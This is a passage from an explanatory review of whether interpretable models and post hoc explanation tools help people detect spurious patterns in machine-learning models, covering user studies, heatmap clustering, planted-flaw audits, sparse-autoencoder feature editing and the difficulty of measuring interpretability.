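Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people who had experience of machine learning. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. The rearranged charts made people less confident in the model but not significantly less willing to deploy it, and about two thirds of all respondents rated it as more ready for deployment than not. Only 1.9% accurately described what the score axis on a plot of a single feature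 represented, and almost half did not understand it at all.

A person who reads a chart correctly can still infer more than it shows. Participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) were good at understanding what an explanation stated but struggled to identify what it left unspecified. For example, a shape function for asthma shows how the model adjusts a patient's risk but not why asthma patients survived, and a reader may guess the reason without noticing that it is a guess.

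Some of the survey's results favor readable models. People who used the GAM read their charts more accurately than people who used SHAP and found the work less demanding. They also had less confidence in the model when the charts were scrambled. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model, although the team had not planned that analysis. The tools explained different models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of readability, but over-trust was clearly not limited to GAMs.

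People who read a GAM directly also avoid the errors that post hoc explanation methods can introduce. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) took a readable model, whose exact feature importances anyone can compute, and checked how well post hoc methods recovered them. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. One version of SHAP reached 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500. LIME, another popular method, stayed near 0.63 however many samples it had, and got roughly half of the ten most influential features wrong. People who read a GAM directly can still make the mistake of the participant who accepted the spike at 38, which the GAM had plotted correctly.

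Better procedures might help more than better charts. *DECODE* (2026) describes experts checking explanations of features inside a language model, meaning patterns of activity that respond to particular text. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each explanation was accurate, and an expert noticed the arbitrary division only by reading the two side by side. The same may well be true of a GAM. The duplicated education feature in the census exercise looks harmless until a reader compares it with the feature it duplicates, and eight of the eleven data scientists missed it.

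In *DECODE*, one expert read the suggested explanations before the underlying examples, and the suggestions influenced what the expert then saw in the examples. People in the apartment experiments did better when they formed their own view first. A hospital could apply this by asking doctors to sketch the curve they expect for each feature before showing them the model's, although none of these studies tried that.

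### Telling an error from a discovery

Even an attentive, sceptical and well-trained inspector can judge whether a shape function is true or spurious only by comparing it with what people already know about the subject. This comparison can go wrong in two ways.

A spurious pattern may fit a plausible story, and the survey by Kaur and colleagues shows that people are good at inventing such stories. One participant approved of the model because it "correctly" gave widowed people a better chance of a high income, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit assets. Another saw only the scrambled charts, which misrepresented what the model relied on, and still gave a plausible explanation for why a college education, a private-sector job, marriage and being white pointed to a high income, saying this "makes actual sense".

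A true pattern may also look absurd. In 1980, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. If a model had shown that ulcer patients who happened to take antibiotics relapsed less often, an expert might well have deleted the curve as a quirk of the data, making the model worse. The physicians may have made this mistake when they raised the pneumonia model's predicted risk for patients over 100.

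This is a problem for the safety argument because machine learning is most useful where it finds patterns that experts do not know about, and experts are least able to check those patterns. A doctor who would spot the asthma effect at once has much less basis for judging a model that lowers its risk estimate for some rare combination of blood results.

*BAM* (2026) argues that complex shape functions are hard to interpret even one at a time, and harder still to check against established knowledge. It proposes much simpler additive models and reports that they predict about as accurately as standard GAMs.

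There is also no single set of curves to check. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that many GAMs can predict about equally well yet have quite different curves. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared several ways of fitting a GAM and found that they could lead to different conclusions about whether a dataset contained racial bias. It warns in particular against preferring models that use few features. If race and neighbourhood carry much the same information, such a model may use only neighbourhood. A reader would then find no curve for race and might conclude that the data were free of bias.

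Inspectors can use this disagreement. If several equally accurate GAMs produce different curves for the same feature, the data have not settled which curve is right, and nobody should treat any one of them as a discovery. Agreement is much weaker evidence that a curve is safe, since three different kinds of readable model all learned the asthma pattern.

Defenders have a better answer, that inspectors don't have to decide on the spot. When they see a strange curve, they can ask how the hospital collected its data, look at individual patients' records, or check whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Caruana's team took this approach with chronic lung disease and chest pain. When an investigation is impractical, people can choose the edit that would do less harm if it turned out to be wrong, as the physicians did for the oldest patients. On this view, inspectors need to know only enough to suspect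 a fault, and can learn the rest by investigating.

That is a good reply for patterns that look odd, but it doesn't help with spurious patterns that look right, because people don't investigate a curve that matches their expectations. If a hospital recorded a dangerous condition only in patients who were already dying, a model trained on its records might learn that patients with the condition die more often. Doctors would find that pattern plausible, but the model would exaggerate the danger to mild cases at a hospital that tests everyone for the condition.

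### Prototypes that match on something else

A GAM makes its predictions by adding up the same curves that people see. In a prototype network, which compares images with stored patches, what people see may differ from what the model uses, so even a perfect inspector could miss a fault.

*This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known network of this kind. The network turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers and treats two patches as similar when their lists are close. People see the patches as pictures and have to work out for themselves what the two have in common. The paper's evidence that they can comes from looking up the patches closest to a given prototype. For one prototype, these were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another, all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. The paper reports that the nearest patches generally share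 a single meaning.

But closeness between lists of numbers need not match what a person would call a resemblance. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this in two experiments on ProtoPNet. They could make its comparisons go wrong with specially crafted noise and with the slight distortions caused by JPEG compression.

The noise requires an attacker, but photographs are routinely compressed. If most of the waterbird pictures in a training set came from a website that compresses its images heavily, a prototype network could learn to recognise the compression while displaying a patch that shows a webbed foot. An inspector would see a foot matched with a foot and approve the prototype. The network could then fail on waterbird photographs from other sources, even though the inspection had made people more confident in it.

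*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) partly addresses this problem by scoring how much each prototype depends on each of five visual characteristics. A viewer can learn, for example, that a prototype depends more on hue than on shape, which narrows down what the resemblance consists of. The scores will still miss any characteristic that the designers did not include.

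The problem does not affect rule lists, scorecards or GAMs, but Rudin and her colleagues recommend partially interpretable networks like these for photographs. The repair also adds a second explanation, produced after training, of what the displayed prototype means. Anyone who relies on it is relying on a post hoc explanation of part of the model, with the drawbacks that Rudin sees in all such explanations.

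## The case for explaining an opaque model afterwards

If the interpretable models available for photographs need a post hoc explanation anyway, a developer may prefer to keep an ordinary network and explain that. The network may be more accurate or already in use at a hospital. On this view, safety depends on finding and removing spurious features, and the tools for doing so can be separate from the model. Such tools have found faults that nobody suspected, but they can also find nothing in a faulty model.

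### Tracing a prediction back to the pixels

An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a prediction. One way to calculate these scores is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output and works backwards. Each neuron passes its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

Rᵢ = sum over j of [zᵢⱼ / (total input to neuron j)] × Rⱼ

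Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and Rⱼ is the relevance that neuron j has already received. Suppose a network gives a photograph a "horse" score of 10, with one neuron contributing 8 and another 2. If three quarters of the first neuron's input came from pixels in one corner, those pixels receive 6 of its 8 points. Each step preserves the total, so the scores of all the pixels add up to 10. A heatmap shows these scores as colours.

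Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to compare a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very accurately in tests. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a previously unnoticed tag naming their source.

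The researchers then edited the photographs to check. Removing the tag greatly reduced the Fisher vector classifier's confidence that the photograph showed a horse, but had almost no effect on the neural network. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

Nobody can read thousands of heatmaps this way, so Lapuschkin's team also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

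1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small, uniform size.
3. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is, and cluster them by similarity.
4. Look for a jump in the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes these similarities. A large jump indicates that the heatmaps fall into well-separated groups, and a person then looks at examples from each.

The horse photographs fell into four groups according to the evidence the Fisher vector classifier used. It used a horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the source tag in the last two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones.

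SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of non-square ones. In aeroplane images the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The team had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 object classes by hand and missed this. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

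Clustering works less well when the spurious feature is complex or the exceptions to it are rare. Delzer and Bender found both problems when they used SpRAy to label images by group, which many correction methods require. A heatmap also shows only where the evidence is. If a network relies on the colour of a bird's feathers when it should rely on their pattern, the heatmap will not reveal the error, because colour and pattern lie in the same pixels. Clustering relevance scores from deeper layers can sometimes separate such features, but people cannot view those scores as a picture.

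*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that compares heatmaps from three models. The first is the model under audit. The second predicts the suspected attribute, such as the background in the bird photographs, and the third learns the original task from data in which that attribute is balanced. If the audited model's heatmap resembles the attribute model's more than the balanced model can account for, the audited model is probably relying on the attribute. This method gives a much more specific answer than SpRAy does, but someone must already suspect the attribute and have labels for it.

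### Putting the evidence into words

People reading a heatmap have to work out what the highlighted regions have in common. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, automated this step for models that classify sounds. Their pipeline masks different combinations of short segments in a recording and estimates how much each segment matters from how the classifier's output changes. It keeps the most important tenth of the segments and silences the rest. Six AI systems then caption the remaining audio.

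Next, a language model picks five concepts that recur in the captions for 30 recordings of the same class and are distinctive of that class. It does this separately for each of the six captioning systems, and the pipeline keeps only the concepts picked for at least three of them. The whole procedure needs only query access, meaning that an auditor must be able to get the classifier's predictions but does not have to see inside it.

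To test the pipeline, the researchers paired each of five target sounds with a companion sound that often occurs alongside it. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings where the companion was always present with the target, and another on recordings where the companion was always absent. The table shows how the classifiers trained with the companion performed on test recordings with and without it. The score is the average of accuracy on the target sound and accuracy on everything else.

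| Target and companion | Score with companion | Score without | Companion-related concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

Four classifiers did significantly worse without the companion, so they had learned to rely on it. The pipeline clearly identified three of these four shortcuts. For the fourth, it reported "continuous sound", which the researchers counted as a miss, although someone who checked the recordings might well have recognised the wind. The pipeline correctly reported no clock for the dog classifier and no companion for any of the five classifiers trained without one.

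For the applause classifier trained without laughter, it did report some other odd concepts, namely "explosion", "beep" and "crowd noise". Bolaños and colleagues think the captioning systems misheard dense applause as an explosion and abruptly cut music as a beep. The crowd noise was real, since 21 of the 30 recordings had crowd-related labels. But a caption describes everything audible in a segment, whether or not the classifier relies on it. An auditor who did not know the right answer would have to investigate all three concepts, ideally by testing the classifier on applause without a crowd.

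### When nobody knows what to look for

The horse and aeroplane discoveries do not show how often explanations miss a fault, because nobody reports a fault that everyone missed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting faults in models. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and in each case added a signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a visible tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

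They then confirmed that the models relied on the signal. They added it to images that a model had assigned to other classes and counted how many the model now assigned to the class associated with the signal. They classed a model as spurious if more than 85% of the images switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for any of the signals.

The team tested attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines with examples. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

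Attribution maps were useful to someone who already suspected a visible signal. On hand X-rays with the tag, maps from the simplest method had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map that marked only the tag, and the researchers treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. But maps from a normal model, which did not use the tag, scored 0.56 on the same X-rays, so the maps could make a sound model look faulty. No attribution method reliably exposed the blur.

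An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may only have images without it. The researchers imitated this by comparing the two models' maps on untagged X-rays, and found a similarity of 0.37. They concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the fault. This figure is hard to interpret, since their own scale classes 0.37 as weak similarity, which suggests the maps did differ. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticise this similarity measure for lacking a meaningful baseline. In their toy example, it gave 0.991 for perfect heatmaps and 0.996 for pure noise.

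Adebayo's team also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Half were warned about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
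|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people using concept activation rejected the spurious model, and only when they were warned. That method requires somebody to define the suspicious concept in advance, so it cannot find a signal that nobody has thought of.

Still, the explanations helped somewhat. People who had not been warned rated the spurious model at 3 if they saw any explanation and at 4 if they saw none. Those who saw attribution maps or concept activation also rated it lower than the normal model. But a hospital that accepted a rating of 3 would still have deployed it.

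Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the explanations lacked the information or people had failed to see it. For each of several planted signals, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple images. They then trained another classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model was spurious or normal. Given heatmaps from models it had not seen, this classifier was right 80% of the time when the signal was a small square and 72% when the signal was noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing.

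So the heatmaps contained evidence that people often could not see. But the classifier had learned from 140 models, each labelled as normal or as relying on that signal. Someone auditing a single model for an unknown fault has no such collection.

### Listing suspects and testing them

An auditor can also list many possible spurious patterns and test the model for each. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this for text classifiers. Its main example is a task in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In a widely used training set for this task, the odds that a pair of sentences is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the pair contains the word "never". A model trained on this data may or may not use that pattern.

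The procedure has four stages:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might recur. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as whether the text contains "never".
2. The program runs these tests on the training data and keeps patterns that are strongly associated with a label. The association must hold again in a separate part of the data.
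3. The program checks whether the classifier relies on each pattern. It first looks at examples where the pattern points to the wrong label, to see whether the classifier tends to choose that label anyway. If it does, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning. The code checks that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, the pattern passes.
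4. The same pieces of code divide the training data into groups, and retraining on balanced groups weakens the classifier's reliance on the patterns.

Ten patterns reached the third stage. Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of them in BERT, an older language model, and six in the related model RoBERTa. Both models had trained on the same data, but RoBERTa did not use the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used. Inspecting only the data would not have revealed this difference. In a separate test on classifying reviews as positive or negative, the procedure found patterns in the data but none that the classifier relied on. Retraining to remove those patterns brought no benefit, as expected if the classifier was not using them.

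The repairs also raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on a test set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. On a collection of online comments, retraining brought worst-group accuracy in detecting abuse to 70.1%. This matches a method that required people to label the demographic groups mentioned in each training comment.

Because the patterns are code, anyone can read and rerun them. But a pattern can be tested only if the language model generates it, and many faults have no simple description in code. Also, when an example contains several suspect patterns, the rewriting step by default tries to remove them all, so a fall in probability may come from a pattern other than the one being tested. For the online comments, the researchers used a stricter version that removes one pattern and leaves the others in place.

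### Deleting features inside a network

Researchers have also tried to give an opaque network readable components after training. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this with Pythia-70M, a very small language model. At each layer, the model represents a text as a list of numbers, its activations. A single number in the list usually responds to several unrelated things, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the list x as a sum of features:

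x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction that ideally corresponds to a feature a person can recognise, such as female pronouns. Each f is how strongly that feature is present, and nearly all the f values are zero for any given text. The term b is the same for every text, and ε is what the features don't capture.

The team then trained a classifier on the model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender alone. To find the features that mattered, the researchers estimated how much setting each one to zero would change the classifier's output. A person then read examples of text that activated these features and deleted the features that had nothing to do with the job. The researchers call this method SHIFT.

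They tested the result on balanced data, where a classifier that ignored gender would match people's gender only about half the time:

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After deleting features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After deleting features and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

The best correction that deleted individual neurons instead of features reached only 41.5% accuracy on the worst group. SHIFT also needed no under-represented biographies in its training data, which retraining on balanced groups would require. But gender is one of the first things anyone would suspect in a set of biographies, so the experiment is better evidence that deleting features works than that a person inspecting the features would spot an unexpected fault.

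The part that people cannot read, ε, is also substantial. Marks and colleagues report that it accounts for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations. In their work on grammar, removing ε from the network's main pathway severely disrupted the model. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) continued this work with autoencoders specialised in narrower subjects. It also mapped the features behind a classifier for the same kind of biographies, and the map still included error terms that affected the output.

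A later paper, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives further reasons for caution about such features. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one. The features also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. SHIFT passed its test on balanced biographies, but its deletions might not work on other kinds of writing.

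### Repairing the model

Most opaque models have no single curve or weight that people can correct when they find a fault. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of repairing image classifiers under conditions meant to resemble medical work, with little data and a very strong spurious correlation. They included the same correlation in the validation data, which developers use to choose between versions of a model.

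Two of the methods use no explanations. One trains the network to do better on the group where it performs worst, as Sagawa's team did with the bird photographs, and the other retrains only the network's final layer on balanced groups. Two other methods look for a direction in the network's activations that separates images with the spurious feature from images without it. They then either remove that direction or penalise the network for responding to it.

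The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation, edits an image until the classifier changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate smiling with a bold watermark. The editing program might change the classifier's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" by darkening the watermark without changing the mouth. The teacher would reject this change, and the edited image would be added to the training data with its original label, "not smiling". After enough such images are added, the watermark no longer predicts the label.

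The explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. Bender helped invent that method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The method also relies on the teacher to recognise every bad edit. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but these experiments used a model without the bias. It was also hard to tell which version of a repaired model was best, because the validation data contained so few exceptions to the spurious pattern.

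### What an intervention can confirm

Rudin's main objection to post hoc explanations is that nobody can know when they are right. Pasting a tag onto the picture of the Ferrari answers this objection for one fault, because it tests the classifier itself. Once the classifier's answer changed to "horse", it no longer mattered whether LRP had described the calculation accurately. The same is true when rewriting a sentence changes BERT's answer. An explanation only has to suggest where to look for a fault, and an experiment on the model can then establish whether it is there.

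The experiment still has to isolate the feature being tested. Pasting a tag into an image alters only a small patch of pixels, but rewriting a sentence to remove one word may change several others. Changes inside a network are harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues imagine a neuron in a translation model trained on text where every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. Switching the neuron off might show that it affects the gender of the translation, but not whether it represents doctors or men. The model would be inferring gender from profession only if the neuron represented doctors.

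Interventions also cannot help with a fault that no explanation has revealed. After Lapuschkin's team found the padding, they had no way to know whether the network had also learned to use another accidental feature of the data. A proven limit on how far an explanation's predictions could differ from the model's would help, but none of these methods provides one.

A small GAM has an advantage here because its curves are the whole model. An inspector who has looked at all of them has seen everything that affects a prediction, even if they did not recognise some of the faults. This advantage largely disappears for photographs, because a prototype network also relies on comparisons that nobody can read. To find out whether it was matching feet or compression, an inspector would have to test it on altered images.

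## Why no measure of interpretability is agreed, and what can be counted instead

A hospital choosing between a small GAM and a neural network with added explanations knows how accurate each one is, and would also like to know how interpretable each one is. Researchers have proposed several measures of interpretability, but these capture different things and can rank the same two models in opposite orders. For safety, a more direct option is to put known faults into a model and count how many an inspector finds.

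### Several properties under one name

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noticed that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. He argued that their authors had several different properties in mind:

- **Simulatability** means that a person can take an input and work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and step makes sense by itself.
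- **Algorithmic transparency** means that people understand the training method, and can prove, for example, that it will always settle on the same model.
- **Post hoc interpretability** means that people can learn something useful from an explanation produced after training.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. Nobody could simulate a linear model with 10,000 features, but each of its weights might still make sense. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as ill-defined and sorts its models by Lipton's first three properties.

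Decomposability matters most to the safety argument, because inspectors look for faults one component at a time. But a component's meaning can depend on the rest of the model. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, whose weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without those features, vaccination may partly indicate frailty. An inspector who looked only at the vaccination weight could not tell whether its sign was a fault.

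In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need interpretability when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. For instance, nobody can list, and therefore test, every situation in which a complex system might fail. This helps explain why interpretability is hard to measure. If people could state exactly what they wanted to check, they could often test for it directly.

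Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three levels of evaluation. At the most demanding level, experts do the real job with the model's help, and researchers measure whether they do it better. At the next level, ordinary people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output. At the least demanding level, no people take part, and researchers compute a stand-in such as the number of rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim think a stand-in is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it, though they allow for one when a method is still immature or when testing it on people would be unethical. They also ask how anyone could use sparsity to compare a model that has few features with one that has few prototypes.

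Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues treat interpretability as a latent property, which nobody can set or measure directly. Researchers can change factors that might affect it, such as the number of features, and can measure outcomes, such as how well people predict the model or correct its mistakes. These outcomes don't always improve together. In the apartment experiments, the people who predicted the model best were no better at correcting its mistakes.

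### Counting parts and steps

The simplest measure is size, meaning the number of rules, leaves, terms or non-zero weights. It is easy to compute, developers can build it into training, and it limits how much an inspector has to read. Size sometimes matters more than the type of model. Lipton points out that a long rule list or a deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

But a smaller model can be more misleading. Removing age and immunity from the flu model would make it sparser and could reverse the sign of the vaccination weight. A GAM that uses neighbourhood instead of race scores well on sparsity while hiding a racial bias.

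Another approach is to test how well people can simulate the model, but *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no standard way to do this. That paper used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, while the apartment experiments measured people's errors in dollars.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. Participants first calculated a model's yes-or-no answer for one input. They then said what the answer would be after a small change to that input, with their earlier working in view but no blanks for redoing it. These are the results for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried:

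| Model | Right on the first input | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would be right half the time on each question. The ranking fits the common view that trees and logistic regressions are easier to interpret than networks. But people also beat chance at calculating the network's first answer, because a worksheet led them through the arithmetic line by line. After the change, they did no better than guessing.

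Someone who can simulate a model perfectly may still miss a spurious element in it. For example, a nurse could correctly subtract 0.2 from the log-odds of every pneumonia patient with asthma without asking why. The models in this experiment had features with names like "a" and "b", so participants could not use the subject knowledge that a real inspector relies on.

Slack and colleagues also tested whether counting operations could replace human volunteers. An operation is any arithmetic step or yes-or-no test the computer performs to make a prediction. Each branch of a tree takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the path has ended, and choosing a direction. The leaf takes two more, so a path with 5 branches takes 17 operations and one with 10 takes 32.

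People took longer on both questions as the number of operations rose, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. Their accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees. The researchers suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only the neural networks were that large, so the difficulty could be due to the type of model.

A more basic problem for inspection is that the count covers only one prediction. If every path through a tree has 10 branches, each prediction takes only 32 operations, but the tree has 1,024 leaves, and an inspector would have to read all of them to be sure of seeing a faulty one.

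### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compare classes of models by how much work a computer, rather than a human reader, must do to answer questions about their predictions. They call the class that requires less work more interpretable.

Take an invented scorecard for loans. A good income is worth 3 points, a steady job 2 and savings 1, and the card approves anyone with at least 5 points. One applicant has all three, for a total of 6. The researchers study three questions that people might ask about a prediction like this:

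- What is the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse the decision? The answer is one, since losing the job would leave 4 points.
- What is the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are? The answer is income and job, which are worth 5 points together.
- If we know only that an applicant has a good income, how many of the possible applicants would the card approve? The answer is two of four, the ones with a steady job.

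With three features, anyone can answer these questions by checking every combination. With 100, there are more combinations than any computer could check, so a program can answer them only if a shortcut exists. A program can answer the first two questions about a scorecard by ranking the features by how much they favour the decision and starting with the highest. It can answer the first and third questions about a tree by working upwards from the leaves.

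| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest sufficient set | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Number approved | Easy | Hard | Hard |

"Easy" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no program can guarantee an exact answer that quickly, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Neural networks are never easier than trees or linear models, but trees are easier than linear models on one question and harder on another. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) likewise found trees and linear models easier than networks for "even if" questions, such as how much applicants could change about themselves and still be refused.

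Trees and linear models can lose their advantage when the answers have to be realistic. A program looking for the smallest change that alters a model's output might propose an unrealistic input, such as a five-year-old with a mortgage. *Hard to Explain* (2024) analyses the case where a neural network classifies inputs as realistic or unrealistic. The difficulty of finding an answer then depends mainly on that network, even if the model being explained is a tree or a linear model.

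These results also describe how hard the task is for a computer, in the worst case for a whole class of models. A program can quickly find the fewest input changes that would alter the output of a tree with a million leaves, even though no person could read the tree. Barceló and colleagues accept that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and don't claim theirs is definitive. Because there is no agreed measure, *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) instead studies how easily people can assess a model's safety.

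### Scoring descriptions of components

A sparse autoencoder can divide a language model's activations into tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe. Researchers therefore have another language model describe each feature, then score the description. In a common test called fuzzing, a judge, usually also a language model, reads the description and some excerpts with certain words marked. It then decides whether the marked words match the description. The score is high when the judge's answers agree with where the feature was active.

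The formula used to score descriptions of a neuron affects what a good score means. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine testing a neuron that responds to pets on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If raters see only the three pictures that activate the neuron, "animal" gets a perfect score. If the score depends only on whether the neuron is active on pictures that fit the description, "dog" gets a perfect score. The researchers tested 18 formulas by randomly deleting half of the correct labels or adding extra ones and checking whether the scores fell as they should, and only five passed.

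A good formula can still give high scores to features of little interest. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers, so the copies had learned nothing. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more in smaller models. As a control, the team fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, and scores fell almost to chance.

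Features in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few words. A description like "the word 'station'" predicts very accurately when such a feature responds but reveals nothing the model learned. Features in the trained models became more abstract in later layers, which the scores did not reflect. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing scores with those from a random model, but they don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models. An inspector also can't infer from an accurate description of a component that the component matters to the predictions.

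The test items can also give away the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores them. In 91.3% of the excerpts where a feature was active, its activity peaked on the middle word. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle word is marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active and inactive excerpts, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the same items.

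Neuronpedia does not store which words were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks. If the marks on inactive excerpts were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880. Another rule uses only the number of marks, so its score of 0.969 does not depend on their positions. The language models showed little sign of using the middle-word cue, but only 16 items per judge could have revealed it. Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score a rule can get without using the description.

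### Planting flaws and counting what inspectors find

For the safety argument, the outcome that matters most is whether inspectors find spurious elements. Researchers can measure this in the way doctors evaluate a screening test. They put planted flaws into a model, ask an inspector to flag suspicious components without revealing which are faulty, and calculate two rates:

hit rate = spurious components flagged / all spurious components

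false-alarm rate = sound components flagged / all sound components

Both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are needed, because an inspector can get a perfect hit rate by flagging everything or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing. The data scientists in the census exercise by Kaur and colleagues had a hit rate of 25%, but without a matching count for sound features, the figure doesn't measure how well they distinguished sound features from flawed ones. Adebayo's team came closer to measuring this by having people rate both spurious and normal models.

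Suppose a model has 100 components, 5 of them spurious, and the inspector has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. On average, the inspection gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Sound | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 13.5 | 86.5 | 100 |

Only 4 of the 13.5 flags are right, or about 30%. If a developer deleted every flagged component, the model would lose more than twice as many sound components as spurious ones. The reason is that sound components are so common. Write p for the share of components that are spurious, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Then

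share of flags that are right = ph / [ph + (1 − p)f]

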